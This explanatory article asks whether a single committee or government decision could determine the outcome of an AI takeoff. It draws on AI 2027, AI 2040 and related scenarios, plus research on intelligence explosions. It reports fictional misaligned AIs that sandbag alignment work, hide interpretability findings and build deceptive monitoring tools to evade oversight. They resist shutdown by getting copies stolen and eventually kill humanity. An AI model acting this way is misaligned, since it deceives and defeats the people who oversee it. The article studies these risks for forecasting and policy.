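# Whether a Single Institutional Decision Can Determine the Outcome of an AI Takeoff

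## What would it mean for one decision to determine an AI takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Guesses about how long this would take run from weeks to decades. In some accounts of a very fast takeoff, one choice by a small group determines the whole outcome. The best known of these, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has two endings, which depend on a committee vote on whether to keep using a suspect AI. Whether a real decision could determine the outcome depends on how a takeoff would work and on what "determine" means.

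### The feedback loop

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to measure the speed of a takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the clock time between human-level AI and superintelligence. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very rapid growth by historical standards. The two measures can differ, since AI could improve quickly inside a laboratory while the economy outside hardly changed. Clock time is the relevant measure for anyone who has to make a decision during a takeoff.

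The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI can speed up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper concentrates on software because a developer can put an improved system back to work almost at once, whereas better chips need years of manufacturing and construction. It estimates that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's compute (computing hardware and processing time) could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable models, now employ thousands.

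Several things slow the loop. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need compute, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. Whether the loop sustains itself despite these limits depends on the rate of return to research, meaning how many times automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, the added labour is more than enough to produce the next doubling in the same time, so progress accelerates. If it doubles less than once, the added labour falls short and the acceleration dies away. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings for three subfields of AI research. If returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

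*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the return into two parts and finds a narrower margin. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that only humans can do, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of compute over more tasks. A self-sustaining explosion therefore requires both returns to exceed 1, and the smaller one determines its pace. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A self-sustaining explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulation runs. The model omits shortages of compute for experiments and training, so this figure accounts for only some of the ways the loop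 could stall.

Sarma and colleagues sort expectations into three groups. Some expect the loop to compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps before outsiders can see it. Others expect AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at every step. A third group expects bottlenecks to slow progress so much that a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from superintelligence.

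### The progress multiplier

The loop is usually measured by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research moves with AI help than with humans alone. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a multiplier of N means that one week of software progress with AI help equals N weeks without it, provided compute does not grow much in either case. *Takeoff Forecast* estimates a multiplier of 5 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the best human coder's job faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. It estimates 25 for an AI that does the same with the best human researcher's job, 250 for one vastly better than any human researcher, and 2,000 for superintelligence.

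Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold. The figure for research as a whole is only 5, because experiments still take time to run and somebody still has to decide what to try next.

The forecast's median estimate is that humans alone would need nineteen years to get from the researcher-level AI to the vastly superhuman one. Dividing that by a constant multiplier of 25 gives about nine months. Because the multiplier rises towards 250 during this period, the median dates for the two milestones are only four months apart, and getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about a year in total. Even assuming that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the forecast's 80 per cent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and a disclaimer added in December 2025 states that the forecast rests substantially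 on intuitive judgment.

The figures are guesses, but they show why people who take them seriously worry about individual meetings. At a multiplier of 25, about two years' worth of research at the human pace happens while a committee takes a month to decide. Likewise, a developer's two-month lead over the next developer amounts to about four years of work at that pace.

### Why a few people might hold unusual power

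An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. This may be a nuisance in a system with little to do, but it could affect every later system if the misaligned AI does most of a developer's research. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI might "poison" the development of its successors or get past the measures meant to contain it, while humans lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice. Whoever can order a developer to stop using such a system would hold a power with no close equivalent in an ordinary company.

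The concentration of power among humans is a separate worry. Chan and colleagues argue that checks and balances, whether inside a government or company or between rival ones, depend on nobody being far better than everyone else at making plans and carrying them out. Developers use new systems internally first, so a handful of executives and officials could have abilities that courts and legislatures did not yet know about. Seizing power has also traditionally required the cooperation of many people, and it would require fewer in a state that ran on AI.

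A fast takeoff would also leave less time for each decision. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster, with no change in the speed of human thought. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless reject the all-or-nothing view that only AI alignment matters. They expect many "forks in the road" in rapid succession, on matters from new weapons to the legal standing of digital minds. Even a very fast takeoff might therefore involve dozens of serious decisions rather than one that determines the outcome.

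### Measuring a decisive decision

A forecast does not by itself show whether a decision matters. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who hears that some event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about whether any course of action would change that chance. The official needs two forecasts, one for each option, and the gap between them is a natural measure of how much hangs on the choice. For a body that must choose between X and Y:

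D = P(outcome | the body chooses X) − P(outcome | the body chooses Y)

Here P(outcome | the body chooses X) is the probability of the outcome if the body chooses X. A decision is decisive if D is large and the decision could have gone either way. The second condition excludes cases where the body would never have chosen one of the options. For example, D is large for a board's choice between dissolving a company and keeping it open, because the company's future would be very different if it were dissolved, but the choice isn't decisive if no director would consider voting to dissolve it.

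Suppose, using invented numbers, that a committee in charge of a frontier developer can either slow down or race on. If the chance of lasting human control over AI is 40 per cent if it slows down and 10 per cent if it races, then D = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. That is a very large effect for one decision, and slowing down makes the good outcome four times as likely. But the decision does not determine the outcome, because slowing down would still fail more often than not and racing would sometimes succeed. The decision would determine the outcome only if D were at or near 1, with control almost certain under one choice and almost impossible under the other.

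The comparison has to hold fixed everything that happened before the vote. A committee with a comfortable lead may be more willing to slow down, and the lead may itself make a good outcome more likely. If so, someone who only compared developers that slowed down with developers that raced would attribute the lead's effect to the vote.

In political science, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) define a critical juncture as a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Their paper, *The Study of Critical Junctures*, rates junctures by "probability jump" and "temporal leverage". Probability jump compares the probability of the outcome after the juncture with its lowest point just before or during it, and counts for more the closer the later probability is to 1. Temporal leverage compares how long the effects last with how long the juncture lasts.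 A decision made years in advance that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 can therefore rank above one made in the last hours that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95.

D is related to the probability jump, but it compares one choice with the other, while the jump compares the probability before the decision with the probability after it. Suppose an observer thinks the committee is equally likely to slow down or to race, and puts the chance of lasting control at 25 per cent before the vote. If a vote to slow down would raise that chance to 40 per cent, a vote to race would lower it to 10. The jump is then 15 points either way, and D is 30. The difference between the two measures matters most when a body votes to carry on as before, because the decision may have been momentous even though nothing visibly changes. Capoccia and Kelemen make the same point about institutions, arguing that a juncture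 that leaves the old order intact was still critical if change was possible and the people in charge considered and rejected it.

### Necessary and sufficient

A decision that strictly determined the outcome of an AI takeoff would be both necessary and sufficient for that outcome. A condition is necessary if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the outcome must follow from it. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a fire but not sufficient.

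Hardly anything in politics meets that standard, so *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (García-Montoya and Mahoney, 2019) treats necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree. It defines a critical event as one that is both contingent and causally important. An event is contingent if it was not to be expected and might not have occurred. It is causally important if it was well over 50 per cent necessary or well over 50 per cent sufficient for the outcome, and well above zero on both counts.

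For the invented committee, a vote to slow is only 40 per cent sufficient for lasting human control, but it is 90 per cent necessary, since without it control fails nine times in ten. If the outcome is instead the loss of control and the cause is the vote to race, racing is 90 per cent sufficient but only 40 per cent necessary, because the slower course also loses control in six cases out of ten. D is 0.30 either way, and both votes clear the threshold for causal importance. A person who says that racing would almost certainly be fatal may therefore agree about every number with someone who says that slowing down would probably not save anybody, even though they sound like opponents.

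The claim that a single decision could determine the outcome is stronger than the claim that it could change the odds (D well above zero). A story with two endings brings to mind the stronger claim.

### What the strong claim needs

One decision can determine how a takeoff ends only if five conditions all hold. If any of them partly fails, D shrinks.

1. Options are still open at some identifiable moment. There has to be a date, or at least a short span, when the outcome is unsettled and different choices still lead to different ends. Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish this from a tipping point, where a cause that has built up for years finally crosses a threshold. García-Montoya and Mahoney contrast it with gradual change, in which many small and unremarkable causes push the same way. If the options closed last year, D is zero today, however tense the meeting.

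2. A body has authority over the matter and could choose either way. The body might be a company board, a chief executive, a head of government or a joint committee. A formal right to vote no is not enough. One test that Capoccia and Kelemen describe admits only alternatives that were available to the people concerned, and that they considered and narrowly rejected.

3. The people and systems under that body carry out its order. Suppose that the invented committee votes to slow down, but that half the time its staff, or the AI itself, evade the order and the race goes on. The chance of lasting control after a vote to slow is then midway between 40 and 10 per cent, at 25, and D falls from 0.30 to 0.15.

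4. Others do not cancel the effect. This condition bears hardest on a unilateral pause, a halt or slowdown by one developer or country without agreement from the rest. Experts told Fortune (2026) that a company slowing down alone would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who see a race that they cannot safely slow by themselves. If a rival takes over the racing and brings about the same result, the chance of lasting control is 10 per cent whatever the committee decides, and D is zero.

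5. The effect lasts. A decision can last through path dependence, the tendency of early events to shape later ones because each step makes the next in the same direction more likely. At the extreme this ends in lock-in, a state that has become very hard to reverse. Without something of the kind, a vote to slow might only postpone the danger. Measured by whether humans are in control a year later, its D could be large, and measured over fifty years it could be close to nothing.

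## How does a committee vote divide the two endings of AI 2027?

All five conditions hold in *AI 2027*, at least as the scenario is written. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an American frontier developer, OpenBrain, that comes to suspect in the autumn of 2027 that its best AI is working against it. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind. Ten people vote on what to do. One result leads to the death of almost everyone on Earth by the end of 2030, and the other leads to humans settling the solar system.

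### The evidence against Agent-4

Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027, which keeps DeepCent in the race. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. About 300,000 copies run at fifty times the speed of human thought. The progress multiplier reaches about 50, so the company makes a year's progress every week. Agent-4 also handles much of the company's daily business, including its defences against hackers.

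Agent-4 is misaligned because OpenBrain's training rewarded success at hard tasks but could reward honesty only where someone was able to check the answer. Agent-4 therefore values getting results and advancing AI research, and it treats the company's written rules for its behaviour (the "Spec") as an annoying constraint. It plans to build the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

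AI 2027 tells the reader directly that Agent-4 is misaligned, but OpenBrain's researchers have only indirect signs. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its performance on some alignment research improves. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing this work badly. Probes of the model's internal activity show it thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. The team also deliberately trains some models to be misaligned and finds that its usual methods can't reliably detect or correct the misalignment.

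None of this proves that Agent-4 is misaligned. The probes often raise false alarms, and the deliberately misaligned models show only that if Agent-4 were misaligned too, OpenBrain could not tell. Some colleagues add that Agent-4 could do little harm while an older model, Agent-3, watches it inside secure datacentres. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

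Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such an AI. In that case there would be no vote, so whether the committee gets to choose depends partly on luck.

### The leak and the committee

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials and executives, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

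The White House is worried about misalignment, job losses and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It expands a defence contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit with company leaders. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, an AI that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and the Chinese project is very close behind. They argue that slowing down would give away America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive pretends to be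 neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

The compromise matters because voting to continue roughly means choosing it. Members who vote that way can believe they have dealt with the warning rather than ignored it.

### Two members out of ten

Both endings open with a 6–4 vote. In the race ending, the majority votes to keep using Agent-4 inside the company, and in the slowdown ending, it votes to slow down and reassess. Two members changing sides would reverse the result, and one changing sides would produce a 5–5 tie. The scenario has no rule for ties, but a tie would presumably leave Agent-4 running, since it is already in use.

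Suppose that each of the ten members favours slowing down with probability p and decides independently of the others. The chance that at least six of them favour it is

P(at least 6 of 10) = Σ C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), summed over k = 6, 7, 8, 9, 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of ten. For three values of p this gives:

| p | At least six for slowing | 5–5 tie | At least six for continuing |
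|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 20% | 17% |

A modest change in the members' average probability of voting for a slowdown has a large effect on the committee's decision. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 almost quadruples the chance of a slowdown. A small shift across the whole committee also matters more than winning over one member. If every member starts at 0.5, fully persuading one of them raises the chance of a slowdown from 38 to 50 per cent, while moving all ten to 0.6 raises it to 63 per cent. A newspaper story or an extra month's lead could shift all ten members that much.

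This calculation treats the ten members' votes as independent, but all ten hear the same researchers describe the same evidence. In the classical jury model, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, so the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004) object in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors usually respond to a shared body of evidence and not to the facts. In their model, adding jurors brings the majority's chance of being right closer to the chance that the evidence is not misleading, but never above it.

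Shared evidence also makes close votes rarer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the briefing is persuasive half the time, and that each member favours slowing down with probability 0.8 when it is and 0.2 when it isn't. Overall, each member is still equally likely to vote either way, and the committee still votes to slow down about half the time. But a 6–4 split in either direction now happens only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent when members decide independently. Most votes are lopsided and depend on how persuasive the briefing is. Two wavering members would then matter much less than the people, or the AIs, that prepare the evidence.

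### After a vote to continue

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes to Agent-4, and the warning signs go away. The model is as misaligned as before but more careful. It designs Agent-5 around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. In November, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 after some debate about whether it is safe.

Agent-5 can predict what evidence would make the committee stop it, and makes sure that none appears. For example, it builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts that gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that the model's real thoughts are harmless. This is misleading evidence in Dietrich and List's sense, and increasing the committee from ten members to a thousand would not make it less wrong if it relied on that evidence. The Oversight Committee is delighted with the progress against China and gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

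The October vote could still be reversed for about two months. In November, China's leader, frightened by his own experts' case that the AIs are misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and he agrees with them. In December, Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but it waits because humans could probably still switch it off if they tried. AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. During these two months, Agent-5 is also becoming a trusted adviser to most of the people who could reverse the vote.

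In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public and the economy booms. Each country's AI persuades its military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and by the end of the year American and Chinese factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace. Both countries agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve all of humanity but is the product of a bargain between two misaligned AIs. By mid-2030 people are in the way of Consensus-1's factories, and it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

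In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said the weapon is only one way the outcome could come about. He considers the outcome overdetermined once misaligned AIs run everything and everyone defers to them.

### After a vote to slow down

The slowdown ending reaches human control by a much longer route. After the vote, all of the following has to happen.

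1. Agent-4 has to submit. OpenBrain doesn't shut it down at first, but locks the shared memory through which half a million copies communicate. Since Agent-4 also guards the company's network, the committee has to act before the AI can respond. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group that published *AI 2027*, starts from the premise that Agent-4 might not "go down without a fight". In that version it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it before the order to shut it down arrives.

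2. Outside researchers have to arrive in time. OpenBrain quickly vets several dozen alignment experts and brings them into the project, which makes its expertise about five times as large.

3. The researchers have to prove the deception. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work. The copies cannot agree on a story, and their lies contradict each other. It emerges that Agent-4 had mostly learned how to interpret the inner workings of AI models and was hiding the results, so that it could align its successor to itself. At this point OpenBrain's leaders finally shut it down.

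4. A safer model has to be good enough to use. Safer-1 does its reasoning in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but it can't do any serious plotting without somebody noticing. It gives a progress multiplier of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

5. The government has to take over the compute of OpenBrain's American rivals. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to close the AI projects of the five companies behind OpenBrain and sell it most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. This works because the other companies' leaders accept places in the merged project and do not go to court.

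6. Nobody in charge can seize the AIs for themselves. A few of the leaders fantasise about giving the AIs a secret loyalty to a small group. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them, and partly because a secret loyalty would be hard to hide in a model whose reasoning others can read.

7. China must neither win the race nor start a war. The slowdown costs OpenBrain its lead, and by December DeepCent's models are about as capable. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get that. Engineers have ideas for checking compliance, such as inspecting switched-off chips or fitting chips with devices that report what they are doing, but neither government trusts the other enough. The talks produce nothing, and war does not come.

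8. An alignment method has to work within about three months of the vote. The researchers train many misaligned models, read their reasoning to see what went wrong and adjust the training. The techniques might include spending 40 per cent of the training compute on alignment instead of 1 per cent. In January 2028 they have Safer-2, which really does have the intended goals.

9. The method has to go on working when humans can no longer check it. People cannot fully follow the reasoning of Safer-3, and in April it produces Safer-4, a superintelligence. AIs wrote most of the tests that Safer-4 passes. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain carries on. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

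10. There has to be a settlement with China. DeepCent's latest model is misaligned, and it secretly offers to betray its own government. Safer-4 takes most of the resources in space and leaves the rest to the Chinese AI. A jointly designed AI, running on chips that can run nothing else, enforces the bargain. China's leaders believe that they have signed an ordinary peace treaty.

After that, the Vice President wins the November 2028 election and poverty disappears. In 2030, a bloodless coup aided by AI brings down the Chinese government. Most countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

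In the third step, OpenBrain finds the conclusive evidence only because it slows down. The committee therefore has to vote without that evidence, and would never get it if it required proof before agreeing to slow down.

The slowdown is also short. In February 2028, Safer-3 gives the President three options: hold back, race for a decisive advantage over China, or compromise. He chooses to race, so four months after the committee voted for caution, the country is again going as fast as it can. It takes further luck for this to end well.

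### Necessary but far from sufficient

The chance of getting through all ten steps is the product of each step's chance given that the earlier ones have succeeded. AI 2027 gives no probabilities for the steps, so these numbers are only illustrative. If that chance is 90 per cent for every step, the whole sequence succeeds about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). At 80 per cent per step, the figure is about 11 per cent, and at 70 per cent it is about 3 per cent.

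Multiplying so many probabilities together can give too pessimistic an estimate, because the product covers only one route to the outcome. If the other American companies had refused to give up their compute, for instance, OpenBrain might still have found an alignment method in time. The chance of lasting human control after a vote to slow down is therefore somewhat higher than the product, but it would take many alternative routes to bring that chance close to certainty.

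Suppose the chance of lasting human control is 35 per cent after a vote to slow down and 1 per cent after a vote to race. D, the difference between these chances, is then 0.34. The vote to slow down is 99 per cent necessary for human control, because humans lose control 99 per cent of the time without it, but it is only 35 per cent sufficient. If the chance of control after a vote to slow down were 11 per cent instead, that vote would be just as necessary, but D would be only 0.10.

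These figures also assume that Agent-4 is misaligned, which the reader knows but the committee does not. If the worried researchers were wrong, humans might keep control whichever way the committee voted, and D would be close to zero. A member who gave the researchers an even chance of being right would have to halve the estimate of D, from 0.34 to 0.17.

### Who ends up in control

In the slowdown ending, a small group of people controls the AIs. Once the American projects have merged, the Oversight Committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's Spec. Every member can also read the others' conversations with the AIs, so that no one can get superintelligent help in plotting against the rest.

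The committee could easily decide the 2028 election. Its members support different candidates but agree to give both major parties the same access to AI advice, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might otherwise go to the press. When the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AIs, the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, and voters mostly accept this.

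An appendix on who rules the future concludes that the committee must eventually either hand its power to democratic institutions or use the AIs to subvert them. If it subverted them, it could probably keep its power indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both futures plausible. A divided committee is more likely to hand over its power, because some members could alert Congress and the AIs would not all be working for one side. But some members might have no scruples, or might fear what a superintelligent investigator would find in their past, and the AIs could give them a way to take power with hardly any risk of failure.

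A footnote uses C. S. Lewis's term "conditioners" for those able to shape all later generations as they please. Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart have that role in the race ending, and the Oversight Committee has it in the slowdown ending. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the two endings as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power".

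The vote seems to have less effect on whether democracy survives than on whether humans stay in charge. If humans have a 35 per cent chance of staying in charge after a vote to slow down, and the committee then has a 50 per cent chance of giving up its power, democracy survives about 17 per cent of the time.

### What the authors claim for the branch

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, and repeatedly scrapped it and started over. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each stage. They then returned to the branch point and wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

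The slowdown ending of AI 2027 addresses a different question, which is what would be most likely to leave humans in control if the story started from the same point, with the same misaligned AI and the same concentration of power. AI 2027 favors slowing down, but it rejects many of the other choices in both endings and recommends neither ending. It also acknowledges that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. At the branch point, it warns that predicting the strategy of an AI more capable than the best humans is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It describes this branch as one of many explored and expresses no particular attachment to it.

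Lifland told AXRP that the team spent some time trying to write a slowdown ending that would still work if alignment took more than two or three months to solve, but they couldn't make the necessary international politics realistic. He agreed with the interviewer that the good ending requires humanity to be luckier than it should expect in several places. The team kept two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more confident of disaster than they were.

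Kokotajlo doubts the slowdown would work. In the interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, he said a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, and even a decade might not be if humans did all the research. His team now proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. In an earlier interview, summarised by Rodriguez, he called the slowdown ending a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. Some critics are harsher. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes the good ending to "wildly optimistic miracles".

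AI 2027 assumes the outcome of the vote in each ending rather than deriving it. It does not identify the ten members, explain how the company's side and the government's side divided, or estimate how likely either majority was. It attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present before the vote to race. The comparison between the endings is unusually clean because everything up to the vote is identical, but the size of the difference between them depends entirely on what Kokotajlo and colleagues judged would happen next.

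## Do other scenarios and simulation games turn on a single decision?

In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten makes the decisive choice. The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives that choice to the governments of the United States and China. In the story, they delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the project's announcement, it would have arrived in 2030 without their decisive action.

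The change follows from what the six authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, now expect of companies. They don't expect the front-runner to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone to reduce the danger. If they are right, a company committee would have little time or inclination to work on safety. AI 2040 is mainly a recommendation to governments, but it also predicts what would happen if governments followed it.

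### Five plans for one president

The story divides in 2029, after an American election in which AI was the main issue. The new president has five options.

- Plan A is a deal with China to slow down, with each country able to check what the other is doing. Nearly all AI research becomes public, and companies in many countries catch up with the frontier.
- Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects and spend the extra lead on safety.
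- Plan C is to spend part of the existing lead on safety while staying ahead of China, which limits the delay to a few months.
- Plan D is to let the companies race. The letter stands for "do nothing" or "default".
- Plan S is to shut down the development of more capable AI everywhere.

Plan D requires no decision at all, and the authors consider it the most likely. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consultancy's guide to the scenario and its supplements, reports that five of the authors put the chances of Plan D at between 25 and 50 per cent and those of Plan A at between 3 and 15 per cent. The summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, gives a range of 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it". The looser wording may explain the difference.

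A president can propose Plan A, but China has to accept it. In AI 2040's short accounts of Plans B, C and D, the two countries negotiate but reach no deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. A president who wanted a deal could therefore end up with Plan B or C by refusing to admit Chinese inspectors to American datacentres, which might look like a detail of security policy at the time.

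The agreement also has to survive for more than a decade. Kokotajlo compares it to the Allies' planning in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Training stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries install equipment to verify the deal, and again in the 2030s when AI reaches the limit of what people can control. Each country regulates its own companies and argues with the others about theirs. Kokotajlo thinks that if the plan failed, the most likely cause would be regulators approving a dangerous AI they believed was safe. His next worry is that the deal would break down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A.

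The main story avoids these failures partly by assumption. Scott Alexander helped write the scenario, and a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, explains that America "makes only good choices" in it while everyone else behaves naturally. The president's decision in 2029 is the first of many good ones.

The deal in the story may also come too late. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the deal is made. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. This could start sooner, and China would have more reason to take the offer seriously if America had already accepted some of the burden. Under this plan, the American government can make the first important decision by itself.

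### How much depends on the plan

In a supplement to AI 2040, Lifland estimated the results of each plan, assuming that the United States attempts it from early 2029. He is not confident in the exact figures, which Hamamoto reports as follows. The second column gives the time between an AI that can automate coding and one that could take over the world.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
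|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified deal | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C, with domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C, by the leading company alone | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

D, the difference that the president's choice makes to the probability of avoiding a misaligned takeover, is 0.47 if the alternative to the deal is a race, but only 0.22 if the alternative is sabotage. The size of the decision's effect therefore depends on what the president would otherwise have done.

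The gap between the leading company slowing down and racing is 0.15. This is the closest thing to an estimate of D for the vote in AI 2027, because AI 2040 refers readers to the older scenario's slowdown ending for what follows Plan C and to its race ending for Plan D. The match is imperfect because Lifland's figures do not assume that anyone has caught an AI working against its developer, whereas the committee in AI 2027 already has evidence of this when it votes. If the figures are roughly right, a deal between governments improves on racing by about three times as much as one company's slowdown does.

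The authors disagree about how much choosing the deal over a race would matter, mainly because they disagree about how likely a race is to end well. Their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover are all between 70 and 81 per cent under Plan A, the deal. Under Plan D, the race, Kokotajlo's estimate is 10 per cent and Ryan Greenblatt's is 55. Choosing the deal therefore raises the chance by at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo and by at most 26 for Greenblatt. Someone could accept AI 2040's account of how well the deal would work and still doubt that the president's choice was decisive.

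Such numbers are also hard to interpret because they can reflect differences that no single body controls. For an earlier set of five plans, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under the best and 75 per cent under the worst. The best involves strong international cooperation and ten years of work on safety. In the second-worst, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support, and in the worst almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. No single body could choose between the extremes, because moving from the worst plan to the best would require many companies and governments to change their minds.

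### An order that comes too late

The later scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* keeps the dates of AI 2027 but changes two of its main assumptions. In this version, OpenBrain has close American rivals, and its misaligned AI prepares in case humans shut it down.

As in AI 2027, the warning signs become public and people in authority have to decide how to respond. This time the President makes the right decision and orders OpenBrain to shut the AI down. OpenBrain obeys, but copies of the AI are already running elsewhere. The danger spreads to other countries and gets worse. It recedes only after a bargain in which misaligned AIs receive a large share of the resources in space.

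The President's order is easier to give because a close American rival has a more trustworthy AI that can take over the work. In AI 2027, suspending Agent-4 means giving up most of a lead, whereas in this scenario the country can stop using one company's AI and stay in the race. Competition between companies may therefore increase the chance that somebody decides to shut down a dangerous system, though it also gives each company a reason to hurry.

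The order still has some value, since leaving the AI in charge of the leading company's research would presumably have been worse, but it would have helped much more a few weeks earlier. By the time the President acts, the outcome depends heavily on an earlier and much less dramatic choice, made without a vote, to let the AI help guard the company's network.

### Endings that depend on the technology

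*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios, which range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. They start from different assumptions about whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced AI. No one body controls these conditions. Each scenario has two endings.

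In the scenario Plateau, progress is slowing by early 2027 because developers are running out of good data. The leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. It does so in both endings, which differ in whether the gamble works.

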